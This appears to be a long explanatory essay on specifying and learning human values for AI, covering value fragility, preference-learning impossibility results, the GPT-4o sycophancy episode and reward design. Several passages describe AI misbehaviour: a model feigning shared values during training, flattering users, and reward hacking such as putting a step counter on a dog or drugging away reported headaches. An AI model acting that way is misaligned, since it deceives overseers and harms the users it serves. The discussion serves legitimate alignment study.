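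Dai asked whether a person with no intuitions about some of these questions could reasonably treat this as indifference instead of uncertainty, and so pick any answer. This is reasonable if they would be equally content with the worlds that the different answers produce. But someone with no view about duplicates today might form a strong one after seeing what an AI would build under each rule.

### Writing in a formula or specifying a procedure

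People who expect their considered values to be complicated can rule out any plan that requires writing them down by hand, and have reason to prefer an indirect specification, such as Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. People who expect their values to be simple might find a formula for them within a few decades and write it into an AI. A utilitarian, for example, might do better to settle the details of utilitarianism than to work out how to extrapolate preferences. Dai still preferred to approach the problem through the philosophy of what values are, but he thought this approach needed a better argument than the complexity of value.

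Someone who believes that a formula is simple may still be far from knowing what it is. A utilitarian who has a 90% chance of answering each of the 20 questions correctly has only about a 12% chance of getting them all right, if the errors are independent. One commenter said that even if values are simple, people's knowledge of them is complicated as long as nobody knows what they are, and people can give an AI only that knowledge.

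An indirect specification also works in more cases, at least in principle. If people's considered values are simple, a good procedure for extrapolating them will return the simple formula. The direct plan of writing in the formula by hand succeeds only if the values are simple and the designers have found the right version. With a 30% chance that values are simple and a 12% chance of getting every detail right, the direct plan has a 3.6% chance of success. An indirect specification has many problems too, but it may not need to be very reliable to beat that. This comparison may be too harsh on the direct plan, because it counts a formula with one wrong detail as a complete failure.

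A utilitarian might still object to an indirect specification that combines their preferences with everybody else's. One participant in the thread thought this was an objection to combining preferences, and that utilitarians should still want their own views extrapolated before an AI acts on them.

Carl Shulman, who writes about ethics and advanced AI, gives another reason for caution. Besides a ranking of outcomes, human morality includes ways for people with different rankings to live together, as people with different ideologies do in a liberal society. Most forms of utilitarianism leave these out, and Shulman thinks that, if backed by unlimited power, they would call for outcomes ruinous to nearly everyone now alive. Classical hedonism, for instance, could require taking the means of subsistence from all existing living things. A person could therefore conclude that only pleasure is good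 in itself and still, on reflection, refuse to impose this on others. What that person wanted an AI to do would then be complex, even though their ranking of outcomes was simple.

Some of the thread was about AIs given small tasks. A commenter called cousin_it expected that an AI asked for a cheeseburger would need a lot of specific knowledge about people to avoid, say, killing the neighbour's dog for meat. Dai suggested a simpler goal, which would penalise anything of consequence, except the cheeseburger, that crossed a geographical boundary. He added that failing to think of a simple goal for a task is only weak evidence that none exists, because so many functions are short enough to write by hand. But he doubted that this example would settle whether people's considered values are simple, since what he really wanted might be simpler than the instructions for doing one task without disturbing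 anything else.

### How much a small error would cost

How dangerous it is to write down a formula depends on what happens if the formula is slightly wrong. Yudkowsky's original claim was that a future will contain almost nothing worthwhile unless something with detailed human values shapes it. For example, if an AI's designers forget that people get bored, the future might consist of one delightful experience repeated forever.

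In 2019 the researcher Katja Grace questioned whether values are this fragile. She noted that in the usual examples, someone writes a description by hand and leaves out an entire ingredient, such as consciousness, which is like describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A system that has learned from examples what faces look like also makes mistakes, but what it classifies as a face usually looks very much like one. She expected learned values to be slightly wrong in a similar way, and suspected that the result might be a wonderful future, though not the best possible one.

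John Wentworth replied that "slightly wrong" has no fixed meaning, because two descriptions may be close in human concepts but far apart in an AI's representation of the world, or the other way round. Rohin Shah answered that machine learning seems good at finding the right measure of similarity. Hand-written rules for recognising speech or images would also be fragile, yet learned systems do both. Wentworth wanted a way to check that an AI's concepts matched ours before relying on them, just as an engineer wouldn't build the world's largest bridge merely because smaller ones had stood. Shah was predicting what would probably happen and didn't claim that anyone could guarantee it.

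Alex Turner, who reviewed Grace's essay, thought that people were arguing about different questions. Fragility measures how much the outcome changes when something about the AI changes, so it depends on the kind of error and on what the AI does with it. He mentioned a result that makes the first part precise. Let V be the true value of a future and V′ the AI's version of it, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. If x is the best future according to V′ and y is the best according to V, then

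V(x) ≥ V′(x) − ε ≥ V′(y) − ε ≥ V(y) − 2ε.

If values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, even a perfect optimiser loses at most 0.1. Strong optimisation is therefore safe if the error is small for every future the AI could bring about.

A missing ingredient produces a different kind of error. Suppose a definition describes a good life correctly but omits consciousness. It scores every life in history correctly, because all those people were conscious. But it also gives a score of 1 to a universe of unconscious machines acting out good lives, when the true value is 0, so ε is 1 and the AI may lose everything. Grace's example of faces is harder to classify. A learned system may judge ordinary faces very well, but when researchers searched for images that activated parts of a neural network as much as possible, they often got noise and meaningless patterns. An AI that maximises learned values does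 a similar search.

Wentworth suggested a toy model of which errors matter. Near the best future, value falls off steeply in some directions and gently in others. For example, it might be

V = 1 − 100a² − 0.01b²,

where a and b measure departures from the best future in two respects. An error that leads the AI to choose a = 0.1 destroys all the value, while the same error in b costs only 0.0001. If we knew which respects were steep, we could concentrate on getting those right, or stop the AI from changing them.

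Grace's other doubt was about speed. A slightly mistaken AI that takes over the world overnight may make its mistakes permanent. If AIs gain influence gradually, people can go on correcting them, and the outcome depends on whether the corrections keep pace. She pointed out that individuals, companies and political processes already pull away from what people broadly value, and that forces such as law and social pressure pull them back. She found this alarming, but it wasn't obvious to her that a slightly mistaken AI would be worse. One commenter replied that the harm is limited now largely because no one is far more powerful than everyone else. Others worried that an AI could pretend to share people's values during training, and that its real values might be completely different rather than slightly mistaken.

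People's ability to correct an AI could matter more than the accuracy of its first utility function. An AI that understood and respected people's wish for control would ask them before doing anything drastic, and they could refuse. Another safeguard is to have the AI choose at random among fairly good plans instead of searching for the best one. A mistake in its values then does less damage, because the AI is less likely to pick an unusual plan that rates highly only because of the mistake.

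Extreme fragility also has the odd consequence that most attempts to improve an AI's goals would achieve very little. Shulman considers the view that the future's value is the product of many factors, so that getting several wrong leaves almost nothing. With 20 factors, each at half its ideal level, the future has about one millionth of its possible value. Perfecting one factor doubles this to two millionths, which is still a disaster.

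Carlsmith has applied the fragility argument to differences between people. If small errors in an AI's values would destroy nearly everything of value under strong optimisation, small differences between two people's considered values should do the same. A woman would then have reason to fear an AI that perfectly followed her neighbour's idealised preferences. She could avoid this conclusion by supposing that all humans would reach exactly the same values on reflection, but that is hard to believe if the order of arguments can change which values people reach. She might instead think that her neighbour's ideal world would be a good place to live, even if it wasn't quite her own. She should then also accept that an AI with slightly mistaken values could produce a good world.

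## Learning either target from data

Value learning lets an AI infer what people value from evidence about them when designers can't write it down. The length of a definition still matters, because many definitions will fit the evidence, and a learner usually selects the shorter of two that fit equally well. If pleasure is shorter to define than idealised human preferences, it starts with an advantage. The vat-brain case is one of the few in which evidence could outweigh that advantage.

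### Two hypotheses and a few verdicts

Suppose an AI is considering two hypotheses about what people value, pleasure and pleasure in contact with the real world. If the program for the first hypothesis is 10 bits shorter, and each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, the AI starts out favouring pleasure by 2¹⁰ (1,024) to 1. Nearly everyone in the AI's data got their pleasure in the real world, so both hypotheses predict ordinary examples equally well, and even a million of these examples would not change the odds.

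Suppose a person tells the AI that a future of blissful brains in vats would be bad, and that such verdicts are correct 99% of the time, whichever hypothesis is true. The person is then 99 times as likely to say this if people value contact with the world, so the AI divides the odds of the pleasure hypothesis by 99. It does the same for each further independent verdict.

| Evidence | Odds for plain pleasure | Probability of plain pleasure |
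|---|---|---|
| Any number of ordinary cases | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| One verdict against the vats | about 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Two verdicts | about 1 to 10 | 9.5% |
| Three verdicts | about 1 to 950 | 0.1% |

Each verdict provides about 6.6 bits of evidence. Even if the longer definition needed 1,000 extra bits, 151 independent verdicts would make up the difference. A definition that nobody could write by hand may therefore be learnable from fairly little data, if someone asks the right questions.

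The calculation assumes that the right answer is among the hypotheses and that nothing else fits the verdicts better. Suppose the AI also considers "pleasure in a brain that has a body", which is 5 bits longer than plain pleasure. Vats are bad under this hypothesis too, so it remains 32 times as probable as the hypothesis about contact with the real world, however many people reject the vats. After two verdicts the AI gives it a probability of about 97%. The AI might then leave people's brains in their bodies and keep everyone in bed on a perfect drug, unless somebody had thought to ask about that case.

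The verdicts also have to be independent. Suppose there is a 1 in 200 chance that everyone makes the same mistake about the vats, perhaps out of disgust. Then all the verdicts together can divide the odds in favour of plain pleasure by at most 199, and even a thousand verdicts would leave it ahead by about 5 to 1.

A hedonist will reject the 99% figure. If people can't imagine the vats properly, perhaps 90% would condemn them even if pleasure were all that mattered. If 99% would condemn them when contact matters, each verdict divides the odds by only 1.1, so it takes 73 verdicts to cancel the 10 bits. Those verdicts would hardly be independent, since most would result from the same failure of imagination. How much the AI can learn from a verdict therefore depends on how often people are wrong about such cases, and it can't find that out from more verdicts of the same kind.

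Odds of 1 to 10 may not stop the AI from building vats. In the earlier example, vats produced 500 times as much pleasure as ordinary lives. Suppose ordinary lives score 1 under both hypotheses, and the vats score 500 if pleasure is what matters and 0 if contact matters. After two verdicts the vats have an expected score of about 47, so the AI builds them. After a third verdict their expected score falls to about 0.5, so it doesn't. If the designers instead scale each hypothesis so that its best future scores 1, two verdicts are enough to stop the AI from building the vats. Someone has to choose the scale, because the verdicts don't determine it.

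### What behaviour leaves open

An AI that sees only people's behaviour, including what they say, has to infer both what they want and how reliably they act on it. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), show that behaviour alone isn't enough to tell the two apart, and that favouring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

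They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the worth to that person of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and error. The person's policy π is what they would do in every situation. A planner and a reward explain the behaviour if

p(R) = π.

The AI is assumed to know π perfectly already, so watching the person for longer would tell it nothing new.

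If a woman plays chess badly, several different combinations of wants and planning fit every move she would ever make. She may be trying to win but planning poorly, or trying to lose and planning fairly well. Stranger explanations also fit. Her planner might always produce these moves whatever she wants, in which case she could want anything. She might be perfectly rational and want to make exactly the moves she makes. Or she might want to make any moves but those, and have a planner that always picks what she wants least.

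A preference for short explanations would normally rule out contrived ones like these, but here it probably favours them. Applying a planner to a reward that together explain her behaviour generates her policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. Each strange explanation consists of the policy plus a brief instruction, which puts it close to that minimum. A sensible explanation probably also has to record how her behaviour divides into aims and mistakes. If the policy takes a million bits, the brief instruction takes 100, and the sensible explanation takes 1,001,000 in all, a simplicity prior favours the strange explanation by 2⁹⁰⁰ to 1.

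Mindermann and Armstrong prove that the strange explanations are nearly as short as possible in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They give reasons to think that sensible explanations are longer, but do not prove it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's errors has to include how strong such effects are. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and the same person may change their mind when someone argues with them or asks questions in a different order.

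Even if the conjecture is false, every sensible explanation has a counterpart in which the planner and the reward are both reversed. In the reversed explanation, the woman wants to lose at chess, fall ill and see her children suffer, but she consistently fails at all three. This explanation is about as long as the sensible one, since it needs only two extra minus signs. A difference of a few bits could still make one explanation much more probable than the other, but which one is shorter may depend on whether maximising or minimising is easier to write in the chosen programming language.

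An AI's regret is the difference between the best result available under the true reward function and the result the AI gets. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible regret. The person's behaviour can't rule that reward function out.

This also undermines the odds in the vat example. A mirror-image speaker who condemns the vats wants them built. The AI could treat that condemnation as evidence against plain pleasure only because the example assumed that people usually tell the truth about what they value.

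### Assumptions about human error

Mindermann and Armstrong call such an assumption normative, meaning that it is about people's rewards or planners and we can't learn it from observation alone. The theorem applies to humans too, yet people often agree about what somebody wanted and where that person went wrong, so they must share some normative assumptions.

The usual assumption in machine learning is that people choose better options more often than worse ones. In the standard model, the probability of a choice c is proportional to

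exp(β E[U(c)]),

where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of c and β measures how rational the person is. If two options are worth 1 and 0 and β is 2, the person picks the better one 88% of the time. But if β is −2 and the options are worth −1 and 0, the model predicts exactly the same choices. Researchers exclude the second reading by requiring β to be positive, which is reasonable but isn't something they learned from the data.

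A positive β is not enough, because people's mistakes aren't random. Someone who puts off seeing a dentist every week for ten years will look, in this model, like someone who doesn't much mind toothache. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose assuming instead that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. An AI could then treat many biases as results of shortcuts, and give more weight to decisions people took longer over. They think this may avoid the problem that makes simplicity insufficient. It does make the mirror-image woman implausible, since someone trying to save effort wouldn't work so hard against herself.

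Mindermann and Armstrong were sceptical of a similar idea. They thought that explaining biases as good design for some ancestral environment would be extremely difficult in practice, and would require assuming that people roughly aim to maximise their reproductive fitness, which they don't. The proposal also doesn't obviously exclude the woman who wants to make exactly the moves she makes, because planning is very easy for her. The designers could require people's wants to be compact, but that is a further assumption about people.

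### Looking inside the brain

The theorem concerns behaviour alone, so brain measurements might help. Two people who would make the same moves in every game could have very different brains. If a scan showed activity in the hotspots for liking whenever the woman won, the mirror-image explanation would seem much less plausible.

Someone has to tell the AI that activity in the brain's pleasure circuits indicates something good for the person. Researchers learned this from facial reactions and reports, assuming that animals and people more or less show what they like. Brain measurements therefore replace a large assumption about all human error with a smaller one about a few circuits. This smaller assumption is easier to check and may be all that a pleasure function needs. For idealised preferences, the AI also has to find out what the person cares about besides activity in those circuits.

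Sotala suggests that values are concepts that people have come to associate with reward, and which therefore feel good or bad to think about. A man who has often enjoyed his friends' company comes to value friendship itself, and may still value it after the original reward has stopped. He learned the value partly through pleasure, but what he values is friendship, so an AI that learned this value correctly wouldn't replace his friends with an electrode that stimulates pleasure in his brain.

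In support, Sotala points to an AI system that learned to play 49 Atari video games. In its internal representation of *Space Invaders*, situations with similar expected rewards lay close together even when they looked different on the screen. He takes this as a simple case of concepts organised around reward. In animals, a thing's value also depends on the body's state. Rats usually dislike very salty water, but when they are short of salt, they start to want it even before they have tasted it in that state.

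Sotala's AI would identify a person's sources of reward, map the feelings attached to their concepts, and use the map to rank outcomes. This could correct for some misleading behaviour. In one test, children point to a tray of five treats or a tray of two, knowing that they will get the other tray. Three-year-olds often point to the five and get the two. An AI that relied on their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Sotala focuses on liking rather than wanting because wanting without liking resembles compulsion, but he calls this choice a preliminary conjecture.

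The scheme could go wrong by recommending life in a vat. When the map has no value for a new situation, the AI estimates how much reward the person would receive from living in it, and from this how much they would come to value it. Life in a vat brings enormous reward, so this estimate would favour it. Sotala also has the AI check whether the person's present values would approve of what it plans to do, such as rewriting their brain. Most people's present values would reject the vat, so the AI has to let those values override the estimate, even when it has measured the reward perfectly.

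### What people's concepts refer to

An AI that has a map of someone's concepts must still find what those concepts refer to. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that this is harder than learning which concepts people value. People infer trees, cars and other people's feelings from what reaches their senses, and they value these things themselves, not the sensations or their own estimates of them. For example, a woman may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, although she will never find out.

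Suppose an AI learns human preferences by showing people pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a massacre is taking place in a remote country. If one picture in a thousand shows signs of it and each person looks at 50, about 5% of people will notice. If the AI reduced news coverage of the massacre tenfold, only about 0.5% would notice. The world's average rating would rise without anyone being saved, so the AI would learn that people prefer massacres to go unreported.

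Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't solve this. People can't predict everything an action will cause, and some actions involve things they have no concept of, just as someone in the Middle Ages had no concept of genetic engineering. Their choices also don't reveal their preferences about things they can't affect. A man may care whether strangers on another continent are happy, but if nothing he does affects them, his behaviour can't show how much he cares.

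Some concepts refer to nothing. If a man wants the ghosts in his house to be happy, an AI with an accurate model of the world will have nothing in its model that corresponds to them. An AI that adopted his model could make sense of his wish, but it would make bad predictions. Wentworth thinks this conflict arises whenever people's models of the world are wrong. One reply is that people have often found out that something they cared about doesn't exist, and the AI could learn how they would want it to handle such discoveries. This again requires a model of what people would endorse on reflection.

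An AI can't check anyone's answers about other people's pleasure, although pleasure seems to have an advantage over idealised preferences because it certainly exists and is located in brains. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* gives someone's inner experience of happiness as an example of data that nobody can acquire. People who say that a neighbour, a mouse or a computer program is happy are estimating. An AI trained on their estimates may learn to produce things that look happy to them, similar to the imitation people that critics feared from Hibbard's recogniser. Reports from the being itself are better evidence, but some beings can't give them.

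### What language models change

Large language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including arguments about brains in vats. Philosophers have published judgments about such rare cases for decades, so models can learn from those judgments without first being asked about the cases.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that this makes specifying values easier than researchers such as Yudkowsky and Soares had suggested. His example is GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released that year. It usually followed the intention behind an instruction instead of its literal wording, and it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett expected that designers would soon be able to ask such a model how good an outcome is and use its answers as a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would.

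He distinguishes this from an AI only understanding what people value, since a machine could understand and still keep silent or lie. He cares that the model gives its judgements in a form people can read and could connect to another system. In his view, the complexity of value is a reason for designers to have an AI learn values instead of writing them by hand, but it is little evidence of how hard it is to make AI safe.

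Relative complexity, the length of a program that may read some given data, makes the claim more precise. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each takes 1.6 × 10¹³ bits to store. A program that may use the model needs little more than a one-sentence query about how highly people would rate a future if they were well informed and had thought about it. The same model also shortens the program for pleasure, which could instead query how much pleasure the future contains. The two queries differ by only a few words, so pleasure is at most slightly shorter to specify than considered judgement if the model's answers are good enough to use.

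Soares replies that people always expected an AI to be able to work out what humans value by reading about them, and that "the hard bit is in making it care". A model that correctly describes the case against the vats may still be part of a system that builds them, just as people know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives without regret. Barnett agrees that GPT-4's knowledge doesn't show that it cares, but answers that Soares and others used to treat specifying the utility function as a serious problem in its own right. He quotes Soares's earlier view that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

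They can both be right, since these are separate tasks. A harder question for Barnett is whether judging as well as an ordinary person is good enough. A thorough search for the highest rating tends to find the judge's mistakes, as it would in Hibbard's design. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand much more than human judgement, and regards coherent extrapolated volition as an ideal, not the minimum needed to avoid disaster. This view is more convincing for an AI that consults the judge about a few proposals than for one that searches for whatever the judge will rate highest.

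The model also rates someone's written description of a world, not the world itself. If the description leaves out a massacre, the rating won't reflect it, just as a person's rating wouldn't if they saw only photographs that left it out.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further than Barnett. He holds that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, and that a complete, explicit utility function is impossible. Someone buying a product may care about its price, safety, beauty, reliability and much else. Even with a list of 24 criteria, they couldn't say exactly how the product scores on each one or how to weigh the scores. The number of combinations grows so fast that no computer could evaluate them all.

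The last step is weaker than the rest. Twenty-four yes-or-no criteria have about 17 million combinations, but a program that adds up 24 weighted scores can rate any of them without listing the others. Heylighen shows that people can't supply the weights by introspection, which is a good reason to learn them from data. He also concludes that language models have no goals of their own and take their goals from users' prompts. But developers give these models further training that rewards some answers over others, and the dispositions the models acquire depend on what the rewards measure.

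### Momentary approval and considered judgement

The most common reward is human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the first model to give answers that the second model rates highly.

Training a model on users' immediate approval can make it behave badly, as OpenAI found in April 2025. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal,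 which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it in advance seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

Flattery extends beyond that update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than human advisers did. It also reports two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

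A developer who trained on those ratings would therefore reward advice that seems to leave people worse off. The experiments didn't measure what participants would have thought after a month of reflection, and some of them may have been right not to apologise. But most people probably wouldn't want their advisers chosen for agreeing with them, and approval ratings can't measure that preference.

Developers can also ask evaluators to rate a model's advice after seeing the likely consequences of following it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS*, using a simulation to predict those consequences. In their study with human users, models trained this way helped people achieve their goals more than models trained on immediate feedback did, and people were more satisfied with them.

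This kind of hindsight supplies missing facts, so it resembles extrapolated happiness more than idealised preferences. It is still vulnerable to the problem that Hibbard recognised in his own first design, because an AI that can change people can change what they will think in hindsight. A chatbot that recommends a television has little opportunity to do this, but an assistant that talks to someone every day for years has much more.

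### Rewards from bodies and brains

The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI should learn mainly from the consequences of its own actions. Its rewards would come from measurements of the world instead of a human's opinion of its plans. If someone wanted help getting fit, the reward could combine their heart rate, hours of sleep and steps. For learning Spanish, it could be their exam results. People could also report how a cake tasted or how much a headache hurt, and their feedback would adjust which measurements counted.

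Flattery is less likely to raise a reward based on measured results than one based on a person's judgement of an answer. But an agent rewarded for a person's step count can score well by attaching the step counter to a dog, and an agent rewarded when people report no headache can score well by giving them a strong enough drug. Silver and Sutton expect people to complain when this happens, and the reward to be corrected in response. That should work as long as people notice the problem and the agent can't stop them from complaining.

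Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might resemble the brain, replied that the proposal leaves the central problem unsolved. He thinks nobody has described a reward function that would keep a very capable reinforcement learning agent from turning against its programmers and users. He guesses that a solution can probably be found, because some very intelligent and ambitious humans have good values and he thinks human brains also learn by reinforcement.

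His account of how such agents learn complicates the vat argument. An agent trained with a reward tends to want whatever noticeable thing has usually come just before the reward, and not necessarily the reward itself. If pressing a red button has always brought the reward, the agent may want the button pressed and may not want to short-circuit the wire behind it, even if it knows about the wire. It judges that plan by what it values now, much as a person can understand how cocaine works and still not want any. If it did try the wire, its values would change and it might become addicted.

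Training on a measure of pleasure might therefore produce an AI that values the usual causes of pleasure, such as friendship and good food, and rejects the vats, or it might produce one that values the readings on the scanner. A participant in the discussion of Byrnes's reply thought the first outcome was too delicate to rely on, because an agent that is too simple will be content with a video of the button, while one that is slightly too clever will care about the wire rather than the button. Byrnes answered that an agent that keeps learning will find that the video brings no reward. But neither could say how to make an agent settle on exactly what its designers had in mind.

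Byrnes also distinguishes rewards that depend only on what an agent does from rewards that depend partly on what it is thinking. People seem to have the second kind. Someone choosing between a painless and a painful death for a rabbit can care about the difference even if they will take a pill afterwards and forget the choice. Their future feelings will be the same either way, so the choice must come from how they feel about the rabbit now. A reward based on measured human states gives an AI no comparable reason to care about what the measurements will never show.

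Research on taking rewards directly from the brain is at an early stage. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recorded 25 people during tasks involving a robot that picks up objects and two simple video games. They used near-infrared sensors, which use light to track blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. The team trained classifiers to predict from the recordings how well the robot or the game-playing program was doing. The average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect classifier, was 67% with two levels of performance and 46% with three. Adjusting a classifier with a little data from the individual raised the scores considerably.

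Suppose a reading is right two times in three. It is then twice as likely under the true hypothesis as under the false one, so it takes ten independent readings in agreement to cancel a 10-bit advantage. Collecting that many is quite practical when teaching a robot to pick up a cup, but the readings indicate only whether people think the robot is performing well. To use such readings on the vats, designers would have to choose between recording a brain in bliss and recording a person considering the vats from outside. The two recordings would probably give opposite answers, and a more accurate sensor wouldn't help the designers choose between them.

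### A target other than preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think most of this work aims at the wrong target. They object to treating preferences as the basic facts about what people value, whether an AI learns them from choices, ratings or brain data. A preference records only that someone puts one option above another, without their reasons, and an AI needs those reasons to predict what they would say about something new. For example, a woman may prefer one job to another because it is honest work. To extend her preference to other jobs, the AI has to know what she counts as honest work.

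They also argue that people sometimes have no preference for an AI to learn. Suppose a man can stay in a democracy where he risks severe poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. He may be unable to rank these options and yet not regard them as equally good, since adding a little money to one of them wouldn't make him prefer it. A utility function has to give each option a number, so an AI that maximises it will steer him towards the option with the higher number, although he has formed no preference between them. Idealisation might resolve some of these cases, but if his reasons don't favour either option, there may be no fact about what he would want on reflection.

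Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider idealised preferences only a partial solution. Idealisation works when people change their minds because they have learned something. But an AI can't rely on it when someone's values change through drift, a deliberate decision or a new way of life, since the later values needn't be better informed than the earlier ones. The AI could average over a person's past, present and future selves, but it would have to decide how much weight to give each one.

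Their alternative is to align an AI with the standards of the role it performs. A good general assistant, for example, admits uncertainty about what someone wants, helps them make hard choices without choosing for them, lets their values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others on their behalf. The people affected by a system would negotiate its standards, and different systems would have different ones.

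Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when raters compare two answers for AI developers, they usually judge which is more helpful or truthful, not which would make their own lives go better. The resulting reward measures how well the model performs a task, so it is a mistake to treat it as an estimate of anybody's utility function.

An AI can also go wrong by adding up such scores across different tasks. Suppose an assistant scores 0.6 a step for writing code and 0.9 a step for small talk. Over 100 steps it gets 60 for the code and 90 for the talk, so if it maximises the total, it has a reason to steer its user away from work. One proposed remedy is to give an AI preferences only among ways of doing what it has been asked to do, and no preferences between requests. It would then have no reason to influence what people ask for. Its proponents acknowledge that it is unclear how to build this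 into large systems.

Judging an AI by the standards of a role, such as that of an assistant, avoids the vats because the AI doesn't have to produce the best possible future. An assistant that put everyone in vats against their wishes would be a very bad assistant, even if hedonism were true. The definition can also be less complete, because the standards of a role don't have to rank every possible history of the world.

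An assistant that lets people's values develop without manipulating them needs a way to tell development from manipulation, as did the designers of idealised preferences. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to arrange for her to spend the rest of her life in a vat. A good assistant would make sure she understood what she was giving up, and wouldn't pressure her either way. The people who set its standards would have to decide whether it should then help her, and they are likely to disagree for the same reasons philosophers do.
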